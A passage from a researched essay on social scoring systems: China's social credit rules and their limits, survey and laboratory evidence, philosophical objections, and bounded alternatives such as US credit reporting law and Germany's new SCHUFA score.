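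Rewards can still exclude people, however. Residents graded AA or above can borrow up to 300,000 yuan at a discount without a guarantor, and those graded AAA travel free on public transport. Residents with lower grades lose nothing they had a right to. But a low grade can also keep people out of public jobs, which punishes them whatever the city calls it. Kuo also found that most of the city's public institutions required job applicants to have a grade above C. Recruitment notices for teachers in 2022 and community workers in 2023 set the minimum grade at B.

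Criticism within China has also stopped schemes. Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began grading residents from A to D in 2010 and allotted more than half of the 1,000 points to "social administration", which included family planning and traffic offences. Residents also lost points for spreading rumours online. Critics objected that the government should not score people and that much of the conduct was unrelated to credit, and the county eventually dropped the grades.

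According to Kuo, most local schemes simply count points, but Suzhou's 2015 Osmanthus score, developed with Ant, used a formal weighting method to combine 243 items of information. A plan to penalise video gamers through that score was never carried out. MERICS reads a 2021 revision of the law on administrative penalties as requiring humans to evaluate evidence that officials collect digitally, which suggests that the system is not moving toward full automation.

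### The limits Beijing has set

The central government now tries to limit the system with two lists, one of the information officials may record and one of the penalties they may impose. The NDRC and the central bank issued both lists in a March 2025 notice.

The *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2025) allows 13 kinds of information in credit records, including registration details, court judgments and their enforcement, licences and penalties, professional qualifications, blacklist entries, performance of certain contracts, and honours for honesty. Officials may add anything else only if a law, a regulation or a central policy document allows it. An agency that collects other information for its own work may not use it as credit information. Under these rules, a mayor can't add jaywalking or rude behaviour to credit records without such authority.

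The penalty list allows 14 measures in three groups. The first group takes away rights or adds duties, as when officials ban someone from working in an industry, holding a post, flying or going abroad. These measures need the firmest legal basis. The second group withholds advantages such as government grants and awards, or makes inspections more frequent. The third covers how private bodies use the information, as when a bank lends more cautiously.

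The 2025 Opinions add a rule on scoring individuals. Cities and departments that are able to may evaluate people, but only as a reference when deciding on rewards, and they must leave out private matters and anything unrelated to credit. The rule repeats the NDRC's earlier instruction, now with the authority of the Party leadership.

Both lists were meant to last two years, but the government replaced them after about one. GMT8 Press's *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) reported in April that the new versions again had 13 kinds of information and 14 measures, and would also run for two years. Regular revision lets officials correct mistakes, but because the lists are administrative documents, the same agencies can also change the system's limits.

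Credit repair, the procedure for getting a negative record withdrawn, has had new national rules since 1 April 2026. The *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair*, for which the NDRC is responsible, give everyone a right to apply unless a law or central policy document rules it out. They sort offences into three grades:

| Grade of offence | Examples | How long the record stays public |
|---|---|---|
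| Minor | Warnings, small fines | In principle not at all; three months at most |
| Ordinary | Larger fines, confiscation of illegal property | Three months to one year |
| Serious | Very large fines, loss of a licence, a blacklist entry | One to three years |

To have a record repaired, an applicant must wait out the minimum period, correct the default, comply with any penalty, and publicly promise that the documents submitted are genuine. The application goes through the national website Credit China to the agency that made the record. That agency has three working days to accept the application and seven more to decide, which it can extend by ten in difficult cases. The procedure is free. Someone who lies in an application gets a new record that stays public for three years, and can't repair the old one during that time.

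Besides hiding an entry, repair requires the central platforms to stop sharing the record with other agencies and private credit firms, and requires agencies to lift penalties based on it. In principle, the rules also bar Credit China from publishing any negative information about individuals. This is a substantial protection, but it applies to Credit China and the government's credit platforms. Ministries are invited, but not required, to follow the rules in their own systems. The rules also have no specific provision for the court defaulter list, so the restaurant owner's name still appears in the courts' database.

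### What the limits leave open

A national law could settle these questions, but China doesn't appear to have one. The NDRC published a draft in November 2022, which Kuo criticises for never clearly defining social credit. The 2025 Opinions called for a law again, but the legislature hadn't passed one by January 2026. Provinces and cities have written their own laws, and the central lists of information and penalties let them add to both.

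Chaoyang, a city in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, shows what that permission allows. Its *Social Credit Regulations* (2026), in force since 1 September 2026, cite no national social credit law. They let the city draw up its own supplements to the catalogue of information and the list of penalties where "social governance", market supervision or public services require it. The city can also create blacklists that apply only in Chaoyang. A resident could therefore be restricted there for something that would not lead to restrictions in the next city.

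Chaoyang's officials must also consult credit records in many decisions, including those on licensing, inspections, public contracts, the hiring and promotion of state employees, awards, and the vetting of candidates for the local people's congress. A regulator's finding about a business can therefore count against its owner as a candidate for the congress.

The same regulations contain safeguards. Officials need a court judgment, a penalty decision or a similar formal document before they can record misconduct. They must tell people before blacklisting them and hear their defence, which goes further than many of the rules Klöber examined in 2023. Residents can see their own records and where each entry came from. Officials face discipline if they invent a penalty or fail to check credit records when the rules require it. A cautious official will probably avoid the second offence by checking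 everything.

Even the process for restoring credit considers conduct from other parts of life. People in Chaoyang can restore their credit partly by taking part in charitable activities, as well as by correcting what they did wrong, though volunteering is weak evidence of whether a shopkeeper will sell safe food.

The central government is widening the system while tidying it. The Opinions call for new blacklists covering the property market, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts. They also encourage online platforms to restrict offenders identified by other platforms, and seek closer credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online publishers. Agencies are to share information by default. Local officials have also stretched existing powers. MERICS reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic some cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask, and that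 Anqing listed someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school over compulsory teaching in Mandarin.

These cases show why restricting social credit to "breaches of law" may not limit it much. If the law forbids criticism or protest, a system that enforces the law will punish critics and protesters. The restriction protects people better from a mayor's arbitrary decisions than from the central government.

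### What Chinese people think of it

The best-known survey of Chinese opinion on social credit is by Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, who questioned 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 for *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019). About 80% approved of social credit systems, 1% disapproved and the rest were neutral. Approval was strongest among older, richer, better-educated and urban people. Kostka suggests that many saw the systems as a remedy for dishonest business and weak enforcement, which is also the government's argument for them.

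It is less clear what respondents were approving of. More than 80% used a commercial system, mostly Sesame Credit, while only 7% said they were in a local government scheme. Someone who has used an app to rent a bicycle without a deposit may well approve of "social credit" without having an opinion on the court list.

In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao used an experiment with 750 college students in three regions to test how information about the system affects support for it. Students who read about its potential for repression supported it significantly less than those who didn't. Reading about its role in keeping social order did not raise support, perhaps because students had already heard that argument many times. In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned of the system from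 state media were more supportive. This correlation may not be causal, since people who trust the government may also watch more state television.

Approval figures for social credit are hard to interpret because few people would risk telling a stranger that they oppose a government programme for detecting untrustworthy citizens. Researchers can estimate the effect of this fear with a list experiment, in which half the respondents see several harmless statements and the other half see the same ones plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) and found 50%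 to 70% support for the Communist Party, compared with over 90% in surveys that asked directly.

Subtracting that gap from Kostka's 80% would not give the true figure, because opposing a credit system is less dangerous than opposing the Party. Real approval is probably lower than the survey found, and the 1% disapproval figure is almost certainly too low. The experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao is more reliable, because students were randomly assigned what to read and both groups had reason to answer cautiously. If reading about repression also made students more cautious, support fell by more than the experiment measured.

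People can also support the system's aim but worry about how it is carried out. In a China Youth Daily survey that MERICS cites, 83.9% of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it.

### Whether it raises compliance or trust

The evidence that the system works is much weaker than the evidence that it is popular. Rongcheng came first among county-level cities in the official credit rankings for five years running, but these rankings mainly measure how well a city has carried out the policy. The model-city criteria also reward implementation, giving a city a tenth of a point for running a campaign whether or not anyone becomes more honest. The share of companies on blacklists fell by 0.21 percentage points to 1.1% between 2018 and 2019, but MERICS suggests that tighter rules on listing may explain the fall, in which case it would not be evidence of a change in how companies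 behaved.

The court defaulter list has the best claim to success. Its aim is specific, its restrictions are severe, and a court can check whether the debtor has paid. MERICS reports that officials consider it effective. Still, some listed debtors would have paid anyway, and in the same years Chinese courts gained other ways to find money, such as electronic searches of bank accounts. A convincing test would compare listed debtors with similar unlisted ones, and would also count those who paid less because being listed had lost them work.

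It is harder to show that the system builds trust than that it gets debts paid. When the restaurant owner pays her supplier so that she can fly again, she obeys the judgment and the supplier is better off. But the supplier has also learned that she pays when a court bars her from flying, which is no reason to give her credit next time without a court to enforce the debt.

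## The case against scoring people at all

Some critics think any general score of a person has faults that better rules can't fix, though few authors hold this view without reservation. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) call for safeguards rather than abolition, and several others object mainly to scoring by the state. Together, these authors raise objections about dignity, motives, power and merit, some of which apply to an eBay seller's rating as well as to a citizen's points total.

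### A person as a total

To combine a donation, an unpaid bill and a traffic offence into a general score, officials have to decide how much of one equals how much of another. The total then hides which acts produced it and why the person did them. In Meritown, someone who abused a relative and then volunteered can have the same total as someone who did neither. Critics object that the volunteering did nothing for the relative. They also object to treating a person as the balance of past acts, which leaves someone who regrets what they did no way to show it except by earning points. Cheung and Chen, in *From Datafication to Data State*, list the "decontextualized evaluation of individuals" among the inherent defects of China's system.

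One answer, which Citron and Pasquale say the credit industry uses, is to collect more data so that no single act counts for too much. Suppose a lender's model treats buying generic brands as a sign of financial distress. A shopper who is merely thrifty might pay more interest, but supporters say her other purchases will reveal her financial strength and correct the score. Citron and Pasquale reply that outsiders can't check this because the formulas are secret. Collecting more data also requires the lender to watch more of her life, which makes the problem of dignity worse. The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy state the principle in a sentence that gave the book review *Every Relevant Detail* its title: "In principle, every relevant detail should be captured".

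Fourcade and Healy also worry about equality. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, they argue that twentieth-century liberal law treated people as "nominally equal" and insisted on judging them as individuals. Individual scores seem to fit that ideal better than crude group labels do, yet they weaken the categories of inclusion and exclusion that the law was designed to address. A court has clearer grounds to act against a landlord who rejects a religious minority than against one who ranks all applicants and rejects the bottom fifth.

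In *How to Make the Perfect Citizen?*, Orgad and Reijers (2021) apply a similar concern to China, arguing that social credit puts a particular idea of civic virtue into practice. They call the result "cybernetic citizenship", after the study of control through feedback, because the state measures conduct, responds to it and measures again. They think social credit would change what citizenship is, since citizens normally have the same standing however well they behave. They warn that similar practices are spreading in liberal democracies.

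Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, disputed the factual premise in a debate with Reijers published by the EUI, a European research university. He pointed out that the national system has no such score and mostly gathers records the government already creates. The objection therefore fits Rongcheng's grades much better than the national system.

The best general reply to the dignity argument is that people get judged anyway. Employers and neighbours sum others up from impressions, or from gossip, which is worse evidence. This reply supports keeping records, but it only weakly supports combining them into a score, because a list of someone's debts, convictions and donations is more informative than the total. The dignity argument has little force against a seller rating, though, because a buyer who sees 99% learns about the seller's deliveries and has no reason to draw conclusions about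 the seller as a parent or a citizen.

### Public shaming

Publishing a low score adds shame to its other consequences. In September 2015 the founders of the app Peeple announced that users could rate any other person from one to five. Doctorow (2016) warned in *Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies* that organised harassers could wreck someone's job and private life by giving them one star en masse. After an outcry, the founders promised that people would have to opt in and could suppress negative reviews. Doctorow thought these changes would make the app worse than useless.

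Peeple could not escape this dilemma because its users rated the whole person. eBay can require a sale before anyone rates a seller, and can check a complaint against the listing. A rating of someone's general character isn't tied to any comparable event, so the operator must either trust the crowd or let the person being rated suppress its ratings.

A court that puts a debtor's face on a bus can't control how many strangers see it or how they react, so it can't match the shame to the debt. Most of those strangers will never lend the debtor money, whereas an eBay complaint reaches people who can use it to decide whether to buy. Crowds also shame people without any scoring system, though, and an official notice can at least be accurate and temporary.

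### Acting for the score

According to the motivation argument, scoring changes people's reasons for acting. A son who used to visit his mother because she was lonely now visits for the points, which is a different act even if he stays just as long. In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo raise the possibility that people will internalise their scores and regulate themselves by the system's rules. They also ask how anyone could exercise moral judgment inside a system that continually adjusts their behaviour and might change their values.

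Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have tested parts of this in the laboratory. *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2024) analyses the behaviour of 148 people, mostly students, who played a repeated trust game in groups of four strangers. In each round, one player in a pair could send up to 10 units to the other. The experimenters doubled the amount, and the receiver chose how much to send back. The experimenters considered it fair to return three-quarters of the doubled amount, which left both players equally well off.

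In some groups, receivers who sent back less than that lost points from a starting total of 1,000. A player who received 20 units and kept them all lost 38 points. The points determined a standing from A to E, and senders could look up a partner's standing before deciding how much to send. Other groups had no scores, only reminders to treat one another fairly.

Receivers sent back an average of 52% in groups that got only reminders, 59% in groups where players knew their standing but not the points behind it, and 67% in groups where they also saw their points and the thresholds for each standing. Scores therefore improved conduct more than appeals to fairness did. But the experimenters never removed the scores to see whether the improvement would last, and critics of scoring expect it wouldn't.

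A second experiment tested people's motives more directly. Loefflad and Grossklags (2024), in *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions*, had 375 people at two German universities play a similar game for 18 rounds. This time players saw only their own score, and a good score earned them no money. After the game, they had to imagine that their city used the score for something unrelated, either cultural benefits or a better chance of a university place. At that point, 283 players had a good score and 92 had a bad one.

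The researchers then asked what each player would send back out of 20 units if the game began again. Players with good scores said 14.5 on average, close to the fair amount of 15, and those with bad scores said 12.7. The low scorers' figure was 21 percentage points more than they had returned on their first turn, compared with 2 points for the high scorers. High scorers planned to return more if they considered the system legitimate, but the researchers found no such link among low scorers, who also felt less respected. Loefflad and Grossklags suggest that the low scorers planned to return more because they felt coerced.

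That would support the motivation argument, but the evidence is weak. Low scorers had more room to improve because they had returned less to begin with, and the researchers inferred coercion from the lack of a correlation in a group of 92. Players judged the system about equally fair and legitimate whether the stakes were low, as with museum visits, or high, as with university admission.

Defenders of scoring can reply that mixed motives are normal. Shopkeepers have always been honest partly to keep their customers, and a buyer whose parcel arrives on time doesn't mind if the seller wanted a good rating. The argument therefore barely affects seller ratings, but it is much stronger against points for acts whose value depends partly on motive, such as caring for a parent or volunteering. Rongcheng used to give points for another such act, donating blood, but has stopped.

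### Power over the people scored

In political philosophy, domination means living under a power that someone else can use as they please, even if that person is kind. Whoever keeps a general score has this power if they can change what counts without answering to the people they score. Rongcheng's 2021 reforms made life easier for residents with low grades, but residents still depended on officials to relax the rules and to keep them relaxed.

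Private scorers can be just as arbitrary. Citron and Pasquale cite a US government complaint about a credit card company that rated customers as riskier if they had paid by card for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. They also mention that the authorities designated some political activists as likely to commit crimes. Scoring is less one-sided on websites where tenants rate landlords or students rate professors, but Citron and Pasquale observe that in business and management it is more often powerful organisations that rank individuals.

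When a government scores its citizens, it also reverses accountability. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, in Made in China Journal, argues that a complete social credit system would make citizens answerable to their rulers and let the state and financial firms decide what honesty means. Cristianini and Scantamburlo ask whether scores could produce a new class system, and how much power people would have if they could influence it.

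Making a score voluntary may not remove this power. Fourcade and Healy, in *The Ordinal Society* (2024), find the same logic of ranking in markets, public debate and the state. Their publisher writes in its summary that "nobody wants to ride with an unrated cab driver anymore". Once most people have a rating, those who decline one look as if they have something to hide. Drivers and online sellers already face this pressure, so the domination argument also applies to narrow ratings. But a seller risks only sales on one site, while a resident with a bad general score has no other city government to turn to.

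Defenders of formal scores reasonably answer that abolishing them would not end scoring. Bauer and Gill (2023) point out in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that predictive scores already affect millions of people, who often don't notice them. If a legislature banned formal credit scores, lenders would still have to choose between applicants, and might use private lists or hunches that no applicant could see. The nearest evidence comes from the ban-the-box experiment, in which employers who could no longer ask about convictions appear to have guessed from race. Citron and Pasquale would rather open scores to scrutiny, by having regulators test scoring systems for accuracy and bias and letting people challenge their results before a human reviewer.

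This answer is convincing only where someone must make a decision. A lender must decide whom to lend to, so if one method is banned, it will use another. But no one has to decide how good a citizen someone is overall. A city that abolished its general score would still need to issue permits and collect fines, but it could use the relevant records for both.

Openness can also make people harsher toward those with poor records. In the first Munich experiment, players who could see their points and the thresholds considered the system fairer and more legitimate than those who saw only their standing. They trusted one another more, sending 7.9 units on average against 6.4, and earned more per round (15.0 units against 13.4). But after allowing for other influences, they sent a partner with a C standing 6.7 units less than one with an A, compared with a difference of 3.5 units in the groups with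 less information. Loefflad and colleagues think that players who understood the scores felt more confident about punishing those who had low ones.

Whether this harshness is a fault is debatable. A C in the open system was better evidence that someone kept other people's money, and a reputation system is meant to help people withhold trust from such a person. But the harshness falls on a few people who may already be trying to do better. *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2023), a separate analysis of the same experiment, found that openness also made players feel that the system invaded their privacy, which weakened their intention to comply. Even in the open groups, players had no say in the rules. Publishing a formula lets people anticipate how the scorer will use its power but gives them no control over it.

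### Luck that looks like merit

Cory Doctorow invented one of the best-known fictional reputation systems and later turned against it. In his 2003 novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, nobody lacks material goods, and people use "Whuffie", a score of how much others respect them, to settle disputes such as who gets to run Walt Disney World. Some readers took this as a proposal. In a remark reprinted in Gizmodo's *Cory Doctorow To Fans*, Doctorow called himself "a deep Whuffie sceptic" and said that Whuffie produces a winner-takes-all economy and punishes minority opinions.

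Doctorow's 2016 essay explains how the winners pull ahead. People offer opportunities to those with a good reputation, who can then take credit for successes and blame others for failures, which improves their reputation further. A rich heir who gives away a couple of million without missing it becomes a hero, while a poor person who fosters a child gets almost no recognition. (The essay is less reliable on China, where it expected a compulsory "Citizen Score" within a decade.)

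Real scores can hide luck in the same way. Suppose two people are equally careful with money and both face a sudden repair bill. One has parents who pay it, and the other misses a loan payment. Their credit scores then differ, and a lender may mistake this for a difference in character. The publisher's description of Healy and Fourcade's *The Ordinal Society* calls this laundering social advantage "into an illusion of merit".

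Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, asked participants about their education, finances, social status and moral behaviour, then gave them an A, B or C that supposedly reflected their answers but was actually random. In the first experiment, 1,116 people recruited online decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter tripled and divided equally among four players. People contributed less when they could see one another's grades. Those with an A gave the least, and gave especially little when their partners had low grades.

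In the second experiment, 773 students played a trust game. Receivers returned less to senders with low grades than to senders with high grades who had sent the same amount. Trust also fell when grades were visible, but only by 0.17 credits on average, and the round without grades always came first, so the order may explain some of the drop. In the third experiment, 557 students saw other players' grades and how much those players had contributed in an earlier round. Generosity improved ratings of traits such as trustworthiness and warmth less for players with a C than for players with an A. Participants kept using a meaningless grade even when they had better evidence.

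People also mistake luck for merit without scores, when they judge others by accent, surname or school. A good record can help an outsider compete against those advantages, as it did for the dissimilar strangers in the Airbnb game. The merit argument still applies to seller ratings, since John Swanson's established eBay identity earned more than new ones for the same postcards. But Swanson had built that record by selling postcards, and it helped him only when selling on eBay. A general score would carry such advantages, and the luck in them, into housing, work and education.

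Visible scores raised trust in the Munich experiment and lowered it in the Rotterdam one, so the results seem to contradict each other. The most likely explanation is that the scores measured different things. In Munich, a player's score summarised how they had treated others in the same game, and it changed with their conduct. In Rotterdam, Genevsky's grades were presented as summing up a person's whole life, never changed, and predicted nothing. The experiments also differed in their rules and participants, so this comparison is not a controlled test. Still, the Munich result is hard to reconcile with the claim that scoring people always damages trust, and the Rotterdam result is a reason to be wary of scores that cover the whole person, which are hard to check for accuracy.

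## The case for allowing scores within set limits

A middle position between the supporters and the critics is that a social score is acceptable when its data, purpose and consequences all belong to the same area of life. This allows an eBay rating that affects sales on eBay but rules out a general points total like Meritown's. It is hard to say, though, where one area of life stops and the next begins.

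### Justice in separate spheres

The political philosopher Michael Walzer supplied the theory of justice behind this position in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that each good a society distributes, such as money, medical care, schooling or public office, should be distributed on its own grounds, with medical care going to the sick and office to the competent. These grounds come from what each good means to the people who share it, so they can vary between societies.

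Walzer accepted considerable inequality within a sphere. If voters choose one citizen over another for office, the two are unequal in politics, but neither has a complaint. The injustice begins if the office also gets the winner better medical care or better schools for her children. Walzer called a good "dominant" when people who have it can use it to get goods in other spheres.

The same reasoning applies to disadvantages. Someone who handles money badly may find it harder to borrow, but should keep their place in the hospital queue. Joint punishment in China follows nearly the opposite principle. A general social score would be a dominant good, because a high one would bring loans, promotion and discounts, much as money does where everything is for sale.

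### Information in its own setting

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, built a theory of privacy on Walzer's spheres. Under her theory, called contextual integrity, information should flow only in ways allowed by the norms of the setting where someone gave it. Sharing a fact can therefore be harmless in one setting and breach privacy in another. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) gives the example of a doctor, who may share a patient's symptoms or family history with other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

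Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* explains the theory of contextual integrity before criticising it. The theory describes any flow of information by five things: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Anyone judging a flow first compares it with the established norms of the setting or, for a new technology, with those of the most similar older setting. A flow that departs from these norms is suspect, but it may still be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting, or wider moral and political values, well enough.

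### Late library books and a flat

Suppose a woman returns a dozen library books late over two years and pays the fines. She then applies to rent a flat. The landlord buys a tenant score that includes library records, and it ranks her below another applicant with the same income and rent payment history.

On Walzer's view, the library has already dealt with the late returns in its own sphere by fining the borrower. Flats should go to people on grounds that concern housing, such as need or the ability to pay rent, and returning novels on time is not one of them. Under contextual integrity, passing the record from the library to the landlord is also suspect, because libraries hold such records in confidence. The landlord might reply that the record helps to find reliable tenants. But it would have to help a lot to outweigh the harm to the library, since people who feared for their housing would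 borrow fewer books.

The two theories give different results if the other applicant, who has a spotless library record, chooses to show it to the landlord. She breaks no confidence by sharing her own record, but Walzer's objection still applies because good conduct at the library has given her an advantage in housing, and applicants who keep their records private now look worse. Conversely, a librarian who gossips about what someone reads violates contextual integrity even if nobody acts on the gossip. A bounded system therefore needs one rule about where data may go and another about what a score may be used to decide.

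### Limits in American credit law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 predates both theories but puts much of the middle position into practice. It governs the agencies that compile files on people's borrowing and sell reports on them. An agency may release a report only for a purpose the Act permits, chiefly decisions on credit, insurance, employment and some licences, or a transaction the consumer started. An employer also needs the applicant's written permission. The list is broader than Walzer's principle would suggest, since it lets employers count unpaid bills against job applicants.

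One rule closely resembles contextual integrity. Under the U.S. Code, a credit report can show that someone owes a medical debt, but in most cases it must hide or encode the creditor's name so that a lender can't work out what the treatment was.

The Act also limits how long an agency may report negative records:

| Record | Longest time in a report |
|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 years |
| Civil suit, judgment or arrest | 7 years, or until the legal deadline for suing passes, if that is later |
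| Paid tax lien | 7 years from payment |
| Debt written off or sent to a collector | 7 years, starting 180 days after the missed payments began |
| Most other negative records | 7 years |
| Criminal conviction | No limit |

If someone stopped paying a credit card on 1 March 2020 and the bank later wrote off the debt, the seven years began on 28 August 2020, and the record must disappear by 28 August 2027. A lender can't restart the period by selling the debt to a new collector. Paying doesn't shorten the period either, which weakens the incentive to pay an old debt.

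The limits have large exceptions for jobs paying $75,000 a year or more and for loans and life insurance policies of at least $150,000. Congress set those amounts in 1996 and didn't link them to inflation, so the exceptions now cover many ordinary mortgages and salaries. An agency can also keep storing information that it may no longer report.

The remaining duties deal with mistakes. According to Federal Trade Commission testimony, anyone who refuses a person credit or a job because of a report must notify them and explain that they can get a free copy from the agency that issued it and dispute anything inaccurate. An employer must also give the applicant the report before turning them down. If a lender tells the agency that a consumer disputes a debt, the agency must mark the debt as disputed in every report that includes it.

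### How often credit reports are wrong

The FTC tested the accuracy of credit reports in a study it sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their reports from the three main agencies and encouraged them to dispute any error that might matter. The company behind the FICO score recalculated their scores, and the FTC compared the reports before and after the disputes.

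insideARM, a trade site for debt collectors, gives the main results. Of the participants, 26% found a potentially important error and disputed it, and half of those saw their credit score change. For 5% of consumers, the error could have led to worse terms on a loan. AP's *1 in 5 consumers had credit report error* (2013) puts the share with an error in at least one report at 20%, which suggests that about three-quarters of the people who disputed something had good grounds.

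The low rate of disputes over credit reports is poor evidence that the reports are accurate. *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, from the credit agencies' trade association, CDIA, cites a CFPB finding that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file a dispute, and a 2011 study in which errors lowered people's scores less than 1% of the time. But when researchers reviewed credit reports with consumers, 26% found something to dispute, so most people with an error probably never look. The right to dispute helps those who know they have a reason to use it, which is why the notice after a refusal matters so much.

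The FTC's figures are more than a decade old, and they miss any mistake that an agency wrongly refused to correct, because the researchers measured errors by what the agencies changed. In *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the German government told parliament that it had no findings on how many credit agency entries are wrong.

### SCHUFA publishes its formula

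Germany's largest credit agency, a private company called SCHUFA, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. It launched a new score on 17 March 2026, according to the industry association BIIA. The old method drew on about 250 data points, as PwC Legal describes it. The new one adds up points for twelve criteria, and consumers see the same total as companies do. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists the points:

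| Criterion | Points | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None on record |
| Enquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards, past year | 0–117 | Staying with the same bank |
| Enquiries from other companies, past year | 0–99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | An old card |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | An old contract |
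| New instalment loans, past year | 0–66 | None |
| Time left on instalment loans | 0–61 | No loan, or three years at most |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | A current mortgage |
| Identity check | 0–38 | One on record |
| Newest credit line | 0–36 | None, or one over two years old |
| Instalment loan history | 0–19 | A loan properly repaid |

The maximums add up to exactly 999, the highest possible score, so anyone can check the sum. They can also see how SCHUFA values one fact against another. Someone who settled a default two years ago gets 152 points for payment history, which is 112 fewer than a person with no default. Someone who leaves a home of twenty years loses 94. By this formula, moving house is nearly as bad a sign as a fairly recent default. It can also last longer. SCHUFA deletes most settled defaults after three years, while the mover needs twenty years to earn back all 94 points. (Unpaid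 defaults are in a class of their own. SCHUFA gives no score at all while one is open, and simply tells the company asking that it exists.)

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reviews complaints that advice centres received between March and May. One man said he scored 695 despite having more than €300,000 available and no debts. A 22-year-old objected that the formula treated his age as a risk, because he hadn't had time to build up long-standing contracts. Others lost points for switching to cheaper providers. One person asked, "What has my flat got to do with my finances?" The advice centres recorded especially striking cases, so the complaints can't show how common such problems are. SCHUFA says two-thirds of 18- to 25-year-olds have a score in its "good" or "excellent" classes.

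Publishing the formula helps even people who dislike it, because nobody could question the old scores in the same way. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes a man whose 2023 statement gave probabilities of meeting his obligations that ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank, and did not explain why. His claim reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which called for intelligible explanations and made it easier for consumers to prove that a score had led to a refusal. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported in October that a court in Dresden would have to rehear four such cases.

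SCHUFA's old scores are still in use. The company said about 25% of its client companies used the new score, and it expected about 50% to do so by the end of 2026. Until the rest switch, a person can use the published formula to improve their new score and still lose a contract because of an old one.

Time limits have proved harder to verify than the formula. In July 2026 German media reported that SCHUFA keeps records past their official deletion dates in a separate database. According to banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database*, SCHUFA says it keeps the data for a defined purpose, to let client companies test how the score performs. noyb, a privacy campaign group, calls the practice unlawful and has sent SCHUFA a formal warning. It points out that people who ask for their data don't receive these records. Old data helps test whether a score predicts anything, but people can't dispute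 records they believe have been deleted.

### What makes two areas of life related

The simplest answer to the question about the flat is statistical, but it excludes too little. It treats housing and credit as related if people who stay at one address repay more reliably. With enough data, nearly everything predicts nearly everything else a little. Careful people tend to return books, service their cars and pay the rent, so late library books probably predict late rent. A test of correlation would therefore allow the library record and much of Meritown's rulebook. It would exclude only data that predicts nothing, which a scorer has little reason to collect anyway.

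Bitkom (2024), the German digital industry's association, objected to an early draft of a scoring law, arguing that a list of banned data contradicts the principle of judging data by its statistical relevance. Relevance can be measured, and the ban-the-box experiment suggested that bans can backfire. Requiring data to correlate with the outcome being predicted is therefore a sensible minimum, but correlation alone can't determine which scoring is acceptable.

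A stricter test would admit only conduct that helps to cause the outcome. Income passes, because someone without money can't pay. But one default doesn't usually cause the next. Both tend to come from tight finances or carelessness, so the test would exclude payment history, which is the best evidence a lender has. A looser test that accepts shared causes would admit overdue library books, because carelessness may cause both late returns and late rent. Lenders also shouldn't use some real causes. Serious illness leads to missed payments, yet few people would want banks to score customers on their health.

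Another test is what people could reasonably have expected when they acted. Someone who takes out a loan knows that the next lender will hear about it, but someone who borrows a novel has no such warning. This test is fair in that it lets people plan, but what people expect changes with common practice. If screening companies bought library records for ten years and said so in their terms, library users would have reason to expect this, and the practice would pass the test.

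Nissenbaum guards against this by also asking whether a practice serves the purposes of its setting. Diamantis thinks this leaves too much open to argument. A screening company could compare itself to a landlord who telephones the previous landlord for a reference, while the tenant could compare it to a stranger reading her library card. Diamantis expects the side with more money and experience, usually the company, to win that argument more often in court. Courts have not adopted the theory as a legal rule, so this is a prediction, but the risk is plausible wherever judges have to choose the comparison.

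A legislature can avoid the argument by deciding which data belong together. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski quotes, restricts credit checks to income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) is more detailed. It adds a section on scoring, § 37a, to the Federal Data Protection Act with effect from 20 November 2026. The section lets companies make fully automated decisions with certain scores, including credit scores, which the EU's top court had brought under the general restrictions on such decisions. But the scores may not be based on a person's age, sex, name, address data, social network data, bank account movements or sensitive data such as health records. The remaining data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method,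 and nobody may use the scores for another purpose.

The German list reflects more than relevance. Payments into and out of a bank account are probably the most relevant data a lender could have, but parliament excluded them anyway, presumably because they reveal so much else. It may be wrong for a score to use data from one area of life to judge another, even when the two are closely related.

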